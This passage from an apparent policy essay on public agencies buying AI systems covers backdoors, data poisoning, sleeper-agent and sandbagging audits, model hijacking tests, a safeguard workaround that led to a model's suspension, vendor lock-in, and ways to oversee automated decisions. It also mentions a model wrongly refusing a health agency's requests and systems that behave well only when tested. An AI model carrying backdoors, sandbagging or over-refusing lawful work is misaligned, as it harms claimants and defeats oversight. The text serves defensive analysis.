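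The bank might learn more if it had the program's weights. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that some backdoors remain hidden from an inspector who has the weights and all the training data, but only for particular training methods much simpler than those behind today's language models. They conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted supplier must assume the risk of a backdoor. They are right that tests cannot be relied on to rule one out, but their proof does not show how often suppliers plant them.

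A stranger can only try to influence the training data, which researchers call poisoning. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that 250 planted documents were enough to poison models of every size tested, even though they made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. Researchers had assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training text, which made poisoning large models look impractical. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. In each they planted 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, and found that 100 didn't work.

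This result is worrying because anyone can publish text on the web, but it falls well short of an attack on a benefits system. An official would notice gibberish immediately. Teaching a model to quietly refuse certain claimants would be more complicated and might take more documents. Souly and colleagues also did not show that the backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor.

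An attacker who can only poison the training data is also limited in how well they can hide a trigger. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, points out that poisoned examples can install a trigger only if they can teach the model a rule for recognising it. A defender who has the weights and an equal number of labelled examples can therefore learn the same rule. In experiments on four language models, he found no backdoor that both worked for the attacker and evaded the defender. But the defender first needs to obtain some triggers, perhaps by investigating an earlier attack. The proof also does not cover a vendor that writes a backdoor directly into the weights.

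### When auditors know that something may be hidden

Researchers have built tools to look for backdoors whose triggers are unknown. One is a probe, a simple statistical test applied to a model's internal activity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that probes could detect when a sleeper-agent model was about to misbehave, even though the examples used to set them up contained neither the trigger nor any harmful behaviour. Another tool, described in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), found phrases close in meaning to a sleeper agent's trigger. None of them set off the backdoor, but they would give an investigator a starting point. Both tools need access to the model's internals, which an agency that rents a vendor's service doesn't have.

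Microsoft has built a scanner that searches for triggers a model has memorised. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner flagged 36 of 41 models with a fixed harmful output and none of 13 clean ones. This is a good start, but the largest model had only 14 billion parameters, and the scanner may miss triggers that vary with context. With only 13 clean models tested, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as 20%. Even a 5% rate would be awkward for a government, because if one model in a thousand had a backdoor, the scanner would flag about fifty clean models for every bad one.

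Human auditors have struggled with false alarms too. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest to detect models that hide their abilities during tests. One team prepared five models, two of which did this, and gave the other three harmless oddities such as overusing double negatives. A second team spent 160 working hours questioning the models and examining their internal activity. It identified one of the two that hid their abilities, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three harmless models. After another 80 hours, in which it could also train the models, it classified two of the five correctly, slightly fewer than random guessing would get on average.

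Training on a single worked example of the test task did restore the full performance of both models with hidden behaviour. It sometimes improved models without hidden behaviour too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had any. The contest involved one team of auditors and very few models, so its scores don't reliably estimate how auditors would do in general.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test with 56 models, some of which had secret geopolitical loyalties. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made ten guesses at what it was hiding. With ordinary chat, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which had a second model write many varied prompts, raised this to 58%. Tools that read the models' internals did less well. The investigator also knew that every model was hiding something, which a government would not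 know.

Training data may be more useful for finding hidden behaviour than a model's weights or conversations with it. In an exercise that Anthropic published in March 2025, three of four teams found an objective that colleagues had secretly trained into a model. Those three had the weights and the training data, while the fourth could only converse with the model. One exercise isn't enough to establish which kind of access matters most. Even the makers of open-weight models often withhold their training data.

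### What governments have found in foreign models

In September 2025 the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than those based on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that would divert them from their task. In a benefits agency, such an instruction could be hidden in a claimant's letter. The DeepSeek models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models.

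The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced the results as proof that "American AI dominates". CAISI was testing a rival country's products on the president's instructions, so it would be good for somebody with less at stake to repeat the tests. But the results are specific enough for others to check. Later results did not all favour American companies, so a model's nationality is a poor substitute for testing it. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that none of the publicly known hijacking attacks succeeded against that Chinese model, though it resisted newly developed attacks less well than closed American models did.

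A model's political slant can depend on the language it is used in. CAISI found that answers from Kimi K2 Thinking, another Chinese model, matched about 26% of party talking points in Chinese but only 7% in English. DeepSeek's V3.1 showed a smaller gap, 12% against 5%, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. This will rarely affect decisions about home care, but it could affect an asylum case if officials tested such a model only in English and then used it to summarise Chinese documents about a Uyghur applicant.

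In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek's R1 wrote less secure code when the request mentioned Tibet. Normally, 19% of the programs it wrote had security flaws. When CrowdStrike said the program was for an industrial system in Tibet, the figure rose to about 27%, although the location had nothing to do with the code. CrowdStrike sells protection against such flaws, so it has an interest in finding them. Even so, it thought DeepSeek had probably not done this on purpose, and suggested that training the model to follow official Chinese views might have had an unintended side effect. A tester could confirm the effect by comparing about 400 programs requested with the word "Tibet" and 400 without, but would have no reason to try the word without already suspecting it.

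None of this amounts to finding a backdoor. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 covers general ability, cyber skills, hijacking and safeguards, but includes no search for hidden triggers. Its April 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek's V4 Pro covered ability and cost. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes joint British and American tests of that model, which covered cyberattacks and safeguards. An agency could not conclude from a clean result in any of these tests that the model had no backdoor.

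A test result also may not apply to the product the agency buys. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, and cautions that the same tests might give different results on the developer's service. Further training by a contractor could also change the results. China's own tests are even less help to a buyer. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that a Chinese state research institute tested 15 Chinese models in July 2025 and rated nine of them medium risk, but anonymised most of its results.

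### Deliberate backdoors and ordinary mistakes

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a deliberate backdoor in a system that decides benefits, visas or care. This is weak reassurance, since few agencies have looked and a good backdoor would be hard to find. Governments have unknowingly used other products with hidden behaviour. More than 100 bought cipher machines from the Swiss company Crypto AG. The CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned the company and had rigged its machines so that they could read the messages. In 2020 investigators found that Russian spies had hidden malicious code in an update to SolarWinds' network software, and that several US federal agencies had installed the update.

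Ordinary mistakes have done far more damage in public decision systems than sabotage has. Robodebt and MiDAS made false claims against hundreds of thousands of people, though nobody had sabotaged them. Suppose an agency makes 10,000 decisions a year, and each year there is a 1% chance that somebody uses a backdoor to spoil them all. That averages 100 wrong decisions a year, whereas an ordinary error rate of 3% produces 300.

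The comparison leaves out the risk that a backdoor in a model used by 200 agencies affects them all in the same week. The number of wrong awards may also understate the harm, because anyone who plants a backdoor probably wants money, secrets or power over particular people. An intelligence service, for example, might care about only three visa applications. Most benefits agencies should still put ordinary errors first, but visa offices and police forces have more reason to worry about sabotage.

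### Would a reviewer notice?

A human reviewer has one advantage over testing before purchase because she sees the real claim that contains the trigger. If a backdoor approves a claim from a man with £200,000 in savings, an official who opens his bank statement can catch the wrong approval without knowing anything about backdoors. She needs evidence from outside the program and the power to refuse the claim, as she would for an ordinary error.

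An official reviewing claims is unlikely to notice small changes that each look reasonable. Suppose fifty officials each review 200 claims a year, and a tenth of the claimants were born abroad. The program should refuse 20% of them, but a hidden rule raises this to 30%. Each official then sees, on average, six refusals among her 20 foreign-born claimants instead of four. Chance alone would give her six or more about one year in five, so she has no reason to be suspicious. Across the whole agency there are 300 refusals instead of 200, which would almost never happen by chance.

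A language model can make each refusal more convincing by writing a good explanation for it. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025), an analysis by Germany's federal information-security office and academic researchers, notes that attackers can manipulate explanations to hide the real reason for a result, and can also bribe or threaten the reviewer. The analysis contains no experiment, but it explains how human review can itself be attacked.

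An auditor can look for the hidden rule without access to the weights, by submitting the same claim twice and changing only the country of birth. If the answer changes in repeated tests, the program is using that fact or something closely tied to it. The tests will miss a rule that applies only to people from one town or to claims that contain a particular phrase, unless the auditor thinks to try that town or phrase.

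## What happens when a foreign supplier or its government changes the terms?

Suppose Martin Reid's agency is outside the United States and rents an American company's language model to summarise medical evidence. The model runs on the vendor's computers, so even if it passes every test, the agency can use it only while the vendor is willing and legally able to supply it. The vendor or its government could cut off the service, and American authorities could demand the claimants' data. The vendor could also change the model or the rules for using it, or raise the price once the agency can no longer easily leave.

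### Eighteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 the American company Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of organisations working on cyber defence. Three days later, the company received an export control directive from the US government. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model, including the company's own foreign staff.

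CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive did not order a general shutdown. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic therefore switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, while its other models kept working.

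Anthropic said the government's letter gave no details of its concern. The company later traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify weaknesses in software. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that less capable models, including competitors' models, could do the same things. It argued that if one narrow workaround justified recalling a model, almost no company could release a new one. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a fair and transparent process set out in statute. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* mentions a possible fear that a China-linked group would gain access, but only anonymous sources support this.

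On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. In exchange, The Next Web reports, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, to tell officials about malicious use, and to help write standards for later models. The company also promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models, a share of its computing power, and staff to work with them.

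Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said his office had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve" Fable 5. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) said that the government's role in vetting new models was still unsettled, and that nobody had explained what had changed to address the worry about foreign nationals. The changes Anthropic announced do not include a nationality check.

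Fable 5 was slightly different when it came back. Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless requests more often during routine programming. Fable 5 now passed blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. An agency that had tested Fable 5 on 10 June would have had to test it again in July.

The models were only three days old when they disappeared, so probably no benefits office had come to rely on them. With an established model, the damage would depend largely on whom the agency still employed. Mrs Hale's agency receives about 490 claims in 18 days. At half an hour per claim, three officials could just about decide them by hand in the 12 working days between the directive and its withdrawal. If the agency had let those officials go, or they had forgotten how to assess a claim without a summary, the claims would have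 to wait.

Better nationality checks would leave agencies outside the United States worse off. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a guide by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises companies to consider whether they need controls to identify their users. If Anthropic had had such controls in June, foreign governments would have lost access while American customers kept it, and there would probably have been less pressure to restore the service.

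### The prosecutor's email

Sanctions can cut off a single official from a foreign supplier's services. In February 2025 the US government imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. American companies generally may not provide services to someone under these sanctions. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton, a Swiss provider.

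Microsoft said that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court, and that it had been in touch with the court throughout the process that led to the sanctioned official's disconnection. Both versions can be true, because the court could keep its service while one official lost his account. Microsoft did not say who closed the account. In October 2025 the court confirmed that it would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German package of open-source tools.

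Microsoft has promised to go to court to challenge any order to suspend cloud services to European governments. The promise helps, but a lawsuit can take months, and a vendor usually has to obey the order in the meantime. Anthropic thought the directive of 12 June was a mistake but complied with it the same day.

### Data in one country, orders from another

The CLOUD Act, an American law of 2018, grew out of a dispute over emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland. It requires a provider under US jurisdiction to hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control" in response to a valid order, wherever the data is. Storing Martin's medical file in a Paris data centre does not protect it from such an order if an American company controls the computers.

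Under the Act, American officials need a warrant or another legal order to make a company hand over data stored abroad, and the company can challenge that order. But a company in Europe may face conflicting duties, because under the GDPR a foreign court's order is not by itself enough to justify sending personal data abroad.

In June 2025 a French Senate committee asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to the American authorities without France's agreement. Carniaux said under oath that he could not, and added that it had never happened. His answer was a fair account of the law and is not evidence that Microsoft had given French files to anyone. Another American cloud company would have had to give much the same answer.

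An agency can protect stored files by encrypting them and keeping the keys, so the vendor has only unreadable data to hand over. This works less well with a language model, which cannot summarise Martin's evidence unless the vendor's computers decrypt it. Special hardware can isolate the data during processing, but the agency has to trust the hardware's maker, which may well be American too.

How long the vendor keeps the data also matters. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it began keeping customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to get round the safeguards. That is a sensible precaution against misuse, but the authorities could demand the data during those 30 days.

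### When a government rejects its vendor's rules

A government that buys from a domestic company avoids depending on a foreign government, but it is still subject to the vendor's own rules. The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, experienced this with Anthropic.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the defence department awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept these two prohibitions.

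Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough to conduct lethal autonomous warfare, given what a mistake could do. It also thought that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen when they wrote existing laws. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. The defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, called the company's concerns understandable but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never have a veto over the department.

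On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might endanger national security, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and in early March the department formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws.

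On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic in its case against one designation, finding that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and denied it a fair process. The restrictions existed only in the contract, because Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see directly how the department used Claude. The government had also backed away from its claim that the company had backdoor access to deployed models, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin stressed that the department was free to choose a different vendor.

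On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for the department by two votes to one in the case about the other designation. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the definition depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The judges saw no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but they thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse work that the department considered lawful and necessary. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that it was enough for the court that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

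The department's concern has some basis. In 2025 an ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this, and the record contains no sign of malice, but for a time the company's safeguards obstructed the agency's legitimate work. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank sympathetic to the administration, objects that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

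But any vendor that trains and updates a model can change what it does, even one that accepts all the department's terms. The government could answer that a company that has publicly said what it will refuse to do is more likely to build those refusals into its product. That is a good reason to buy from someone else, but a weaker reason to label the company a danger to national security. It's hard to believe that Hegseth thought Anthropic was likely to commit sabotage, since he had threatened days earlier to force it to keep supplying Claude.

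The D.C. Circuit's ruling stands for now. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicts a rehearing, because the full court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. In the meantime, the department can keep removing Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their work for the department. The ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government.

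Trump told agencies to stop using Claude immediately, but Hegseth said Anthropic would keep serving his department for up to six months, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a note by the law firm Wiley. If the world's best-funded military needs months to replace a supplier it has publicly denounced, a benefits agency should expect to need at least as long.

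### A dollar for the first year

In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for US federal agencies, announced that OpenAI would provide ChatGPT to each agency for $1 for a year. Anthropic offered Claude at the same price, and Google offered its Gemini package for 47 cents. These prices were a bargain for taxpayers and let agencies compare rival products at little cost.

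A vendor that sells at a loss presumably hopes to earn the money back later. Over a year, officials get used to one tool and programmers connect it to the agency's records. The agency is then close to lock-in, where leaving the vendor would cost too much to be a credible option.

Suppose an agency has 2,000 caseworkers. Retraining each of them on a rival's product takes two days, at $300 a day, which comes to $1.2 million. Rebuilding the connections to its records costs another $600,000, and checking the new system on 3,000 old claims costs $60,000. The total cost of leaving, S, is $1.86 million. If a rival charges r a year and the agency judges the move over T years, it saves money by leaving only if its present vendor charges more than

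r + S/T

Over three years, S/T is $620,000 a year. If the rival charges $1 million a year, the present vendor can charge up to $1.62 million a year before switching would save the agency money. The formula also assumes that the agency has time to switch. An agency that must replace a system within days has almost no bargaining power.

ProPublica reported in 2024 that Microsoft had given federal agencies free security upgrades after the SolarWinds attack, and that many later paid for them because switching again would have been expensive and awkward. In the Netherlands, the agency that runs the main roads and waterways had built its systems on VMware, software for running many virtual computers on one machine. The American company Broadcom bought VMware in 2023 and replaced permanent licences with subscriptions, which cost the agency much more. In June 2025 a court in The Hague ordered Broadcom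 to support the agency for up to two years while it moved to other software, but the agency still had to pay for the move.

### What independence costs

Governments can reduce their dependence by buying from domestic suppliers, by having a local company run foreign software, or by running an open-weight model on their own computers. Each option protects better against some of these risks than against others.

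| Arrangement | Foreign government orders a cut-off | Foreign authorities demand data | Vendor changes the model or rules | Price rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign vendor's cloud | Service can stop the same day | The vendor may have to comply | Possible at any time | Possible when the contract ends |
| Foreign software run by a local company | Service continues, but updates may stop | Harder, if only the local company can reach the data | Possible through updates | Possible through licence fees |
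| Domestic vendor | Service continues, but new foreign chips may not arrive | Harder, if no foreign company holds the data | Possible at any time | Possible when the contract ends |
| Open-weight model on the agency's computers | Service continues | No outside vendor holds the data | Only if the agency installs a new version | Hardware and staff may cost more |

Foreign firms sell many of the products that governments buy in the name of sovereignty, meaning control over their own technology. An American company's data centre in Europe keeps the data nearby but is still subject to the CLOUD Act. France has gone further with ventures such as S3NS, a company controlled by the French defence group Thales that runs Google's cloud technology. France's cybersecurity agency certified S3NS's service in December 2025 under rules meant to shield data from foreign law. But S3NS still needs Google's updates,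 and without them its software would slowly become outdated and less secure. A Stanford University policy brief from July 2026 found that sovereign offerings from foreign firms rearrange dependence. That seems right, although a slow decline is a real improvement on a sudden cut-off if the agency uses the time to move elsewhere.

In April 2026 the French state's digital directorate announced that it would move its own computers from Windows to Linux, a free operating system. It also told ministries to plan how to reduce their reliance on technology from outside Europe. The French gendarmerie has moved about 100,000 computers to Linux since 2008. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein, which is replacing Microsoft's office software, estimated its savings on licences at more than €15 million and its one-off costs in 2026 at €9 million. But Munich spent more than a decade moving its staff to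 Linux, then decided in 2017 to return to Windows.

These moves can free an agency from Microsoft's licences, but they do not provide a language model. An official who uses an American chatbot depends on its maker as much on a Linux computer as on a Windows one.

An open-weight model gives the strongest protection against a cut-off, because nobody can remotely withdraw a file that the agency has downloaded. The main obstacle is cost. Suppose the agency processes 10,000 claims a year, each with about 30,000 tokens of evidence (tokens are fragments of words, and vendors charge by the token). At $5 per million tokens, it would pay a vendor $1,500 a year. A server for a very large open-weight model might cost $300,000, or $60,000 a year over five years, and three engineers to maintain it might cost $450,000 a year. An agency running the model alone would therefore pay $510,000 a year. If 50 agencies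 shared the server and the engineers, each would pay $10,200, which is nearly seven times the vendor's price but not much for a public body.

The agency might also have to accept a weaker model. In June 2026 Axios described Chinese open-weight models as rivals to Claude Opus 4.8, the older model that takes over when Fable 5's filter blocks a request. The gap between Fable 5 and these models matters a lot to someone looking for flaws in software, but perhaps very little to an official who wants a medical letter summarised. An agency could measure the difference for its own work by giving its current model and the replacement the same 200 files. If the best open-weight model comes from China, the agency would also have to consider the risk of hidden behaviour, which downloading the model does not remove.

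Domestic developers can offer models that are easier to inspect. In September 2025 Swiss public universities released Apertus, a language model with open weights and documented, reproducible training data. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters, far fewer than the biggest open-weight models, and it was well behind the best commercial models when it came out. Its developers also trained it on American-designed chips, which few countries could avoid at present, but chips that are already installed keep working if the United States stops exports.

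Domestic systems can be just as opaque as foreign ones. Australian officials designed Robodebt, and the Spanish government fought for seven years to keep the code of its electricity-discount program secret. A British supplier could have kept Horizon's error log from sub-postmasters as easily as Fujitsu did. A government that pays extra for a domestic system is protected from foreign governments' orders, but it still won't know the scoring rules unless it insists on seeing them.

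Some agencies can avoid most of these problems by using simpler software. Mrs Hale's agency could run its scoring table on an old computer in its own office, where no foreign government could switch it off. If the agency replaces that table with a rented language model, it should be able to say what claimants will gain.

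## How can a government keep control of a system it cannot fully inspect?

In 2016 the Canadian government moved the pay of about 290,000 public servants to Phoenix, a system that IBM had built from commercial software. Before the launch, the government had replaced about 1,200 pay advisers' jobs across its departments with about 550 at one new centre. Phoenix then paid many people too much, too little or nothing. By mid-2017 the outstanding errors came to more than C$500 million, and many of the people who knew how to correct them had left.

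Officials who review a benefits agency's automated decisions correct some of them and learn things about the vendor's program that the vendor has not told the agency. Because they stay in practice, they can also decide claims themselves if the service stops. An agency that cuts its reviewers to save money loses all of this, and its business case probably includes only their salaries.

Secrecy also makes reviewers look less useful than they are. If the vendor hides its scoring rule, a reviewer can't prove that the rule is wrong, so her overrides look like personal opinion and she makes fewer of them. Her managers notice that she rarely changes a decision and cut her job, which leaves the agency knowing even less about the program.

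An agency that makes 200,000 decisions a year would need 100,000 hours, or just over 60 full-time officials, to make them by hand at half an hour each. If it has kept only five officials and its vendor switches off the service, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 for 18 days in June, those five can decide about one case in twelve. If the vendor knows this, the agency has little bargaining power when the contract comes up for renewal.

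### Justify the system, then ask the public

Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm in high-stakes decisions before they can use it. In the first of two stages, the agency writes a report on why the system is suitable. He would rule out some uses, such as facial recognition by the police, however accurate the algorithm becomes. For other uses, whether an algorithm is suitable depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how far the agency can trust the algorithm, given what is at stake.

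| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy algorithm | The algorithm decides, alone or with a little supervision | People decide, with the algorithm's help if research shows that it improves their decisions |
| Untrustworthy algorithm | People decide, with the algorithm's help if research shows that it improves their decisions | People decide alone |

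The Norwegian tax return belongs in the top left. Mrs Hale's claim belongs on the right, because officials have to judge what she reasonably needs. Green trusts an algorithm only if it has passed rigorous tests and outsiders can examine its code and training data, so a product whose vendor hides its scoring table would belong in the bottom right. This standard is a little harsh, since an agency can learn a lot about a secret program by testing it. But the vendor would lose a sale by keeping the table secret, and few of the court rulings on trade secrets have had that effect.

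If people and the algorithm are to work together, the agency must also show that the people can perform their role. Green suggests cheap online experiments with volunteers, then laboratory tests with the staff who will use the system. After launch, the agency would monitor how staff use the system, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities. He would presume that human oversight doesn't work until an agency proves otherwise. None of the policies he studied required agencies to run such an experiment before launch.

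In the second stage the agency publishes its report, and it may not use the system until the public or an elected body approves. Green's model for local governments is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to report on any surveillance technology they want, discuss it at an open meeting and get the city council's approval. State and federal agencies could adapt the "notice and comment" procedure for American regulations, in which an agency publishes a draft, takes comments and justifies the final version in light of them.

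All this takes time and money. If officials get 8% of the 200,000 decisions a year wrong and the new program would get 5% wrong, each year of delay means 6,000 more wrong decisions. Voters can also reject a good tool, as residents of Flint did when they pressed the city to drop the one that found defective pipes. And a vendor may release several new versions during one consultation. The public would therefore have to approve limits, such as which decisions the system may make and how many errors it may commit, and leave the agency to test each version against them.

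A published report might have stopped Robodebt, because it would have had to explain why a yearly average proved what someone earned in a given fortnight. Waiting several months for such a report is reasonable when a system can take away someone's income, but not when it only sorts mail. Small agencies could share the cost of one report on a product they all use, and each could test its own staff.

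### Checking 200,000 decisions a year

One safeguard is to have someone check every result once the system is running. At ten minutes each, this would take about 33,000 hours a year, the work of roughly 21 people. Ten minutes is also too short to read Martin Reid's 40 pages of medical evidence.

The agency could instead draw 1,000 decisions at random and have officials decide them again from the original evidence, without seeing the program's answers. At an hour each, this takes 1,000 hours. If the officials find that 5% of the program's decisions were wrong, the margin of error at 95% confidence is

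1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / 1,000) ≈ 0.014

or about 1.4 percentage points. The agency then knows that the program probably gets between 3.6% and 6.4% of its decisions wrong, which means between 7,200 and 12,800 people a year. The margin hardly depends on how many decisions the agency makes, so one with two million a year could use a sample of the same size.

The officials will make mistakes too. Suppose they and the program each get 5% of yes-or-no decisions wrong, independently. They will then disagree on about 95 of the 1,000 claims, and the program will be wrong in half of those. A senior official has to settle these disagreements, or the agency will estimate the program's error rate at nearly twice its true value.

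An agency that checks 1,000 claims a year can catch problems sooner by checking about 20 a week than by checking them all in December. If a vendor's update raises the error rate from 5% to 15%, four weeks of checks will find about 12 wrong decisions instead of four, and staff should notice the increase. By then the program will have made about 1,500 extra mistakes. If the agency knows about the update, it could find the problem in an afternoon by running a fixed set of old claims with known answers through the new version.

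A random sample can easily miss faults that affect few people. If 300 of the 200,000 claimants have motor neurone disease, one or two of them will appear in the sample of 1,000, so even a program that got all 300 wrong might escape suspicion. The agency should therefore draw extra claims from small groups that its staff or patients' organisations are worried about, and leave these extra claims out when it calculates the overall error rate.

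Sampling also finds only about 50 of the 10,000 people with wrong decisions. The rest get help only if the agency recognises a pattern and reopens similar cases, or if they appeal to someone who can override the program.

### Where full review is worth the price

Reviewing a particular kind of decision makes sense if the harm it prevents outweighs its cost. If the program gets 5% of decisions wrong, and a reviewer corrects 60% of those errors but wrongly changes 1% of the correct decisions, 100 reviews reduce the number of errors by about two. If each review takes an hour and costs £40, that is roughly £2,000 for each error removed. This is too much to spend to correct a parking permit decision, but cheap if it prevents a false accusation of fraud or the loss of someone's home care.

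Appeals cost less than full review and are a suitable remedy when the agency can correct its mistake later. If it underpays someone by £30 and pays the difference within a fortnight, the harm is probably small. It can't undo a deportation or a fall on the stairs, so decisions that could lead to such harm need a reviewer before they take effect. The case for full review is also stronger when a decision involves wide discretion, because the reviewer is more likely to have relevant information that the program lacks. Canada's impact levels reflect part of this reasoning.

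With invented but plausible numbers, the agency's year might look like this:

| Work | Cases | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding a random sample again | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Full review before cutting support or alleging fraud, at one hour each | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Fresh decisions on appeal, at two hours each | 6,000 | 12,000 |
| Settling disagreements, testing updates and looking for patterns in complaints | | 1,000 |
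| Total | | 24,000 |

This plan takes 9,000 fewer hours than spending ten minutes on every claim. It also employs 15 people who regularly decide claims from the evidence and could take on nearly a quarter of the work if the vendor disappeared. The plan depends on giving reviewers enough time, evidence from outside the program, and real freedom to disagree with the program.

### Parallel running and planted errors

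In parallel running, the old system keeps making the decisions while the new one processes the same claims without affecting anyone. The Australian government's consultants thought it would be prudent to do this for aged care. Canada's Auditor General reported in 2018 that the officials in charge of Phoenix had cancelled a pilot in one department that would have tested whether the system was ready. Much of the evidence for parallel running comes from failed projects like Phoenix, and it is weak because those projects usually had several other faults.

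Still, the method is easy to defend. In three months the agency would process 50,000 claims both ways. If the two systems disagreed on 6% of them, officials could decide a random 300 of those 3,000 claims afresh. If they sided with the new system in 200 cases and the old one in 100, the agency would have good evidence that the new one was better. But this comparison can't reveal mistakes that both systems make. A model trained on past awards will tend to agree with the old system about people with dangerous stairs, so the agency also needs to check some claims on which the two systems agree.

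After the launch, an agency can plant errors to test whether reviewers are paying attention. A 2005 laboratory study by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues suggests that planted errors can also help reviewers stay alert. Volunteers who searched cluttered pictures for tools missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Errors are also uncommon for someone reviewing a fairly accurate program, and planting some gives her more to find. Case files are very different from pictures, though, and an agency can plant only the kinds of error it has already thought of.

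The agency can test its vendor by sending invented claims with known answers through the live system every night. A changed answer would reveal an unannounced update. The invented claims must look real, or a dishonest vendor could program the system to recognize them and behave properly only when tested, as Volkswagen did with its cars' emissions controls.

### Public registers

Some governments publish registers of the algorithms they use. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examined the register of an unnamed Dutch city. It listed 18 systems in use, including Avola, a contractor's program that applies welfare law to a claimant's details and advises caseworkers on eligibility. The researchers asked city officials, ombudsman staff and campaigners to map how the city controlled Avola, and compared the results with what the register disclosed.

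The register showed that the city had assessed Avola's effects on privacy and fundamental rights, but not what the assessments found. When the researchers obtained the rights assessment, they learned that the city did not track error rates. The assessment described errors as "so marginal that no number can be attached to it". Complaints went to the caseworker responsible for the claim, and possibly nobody added them up.

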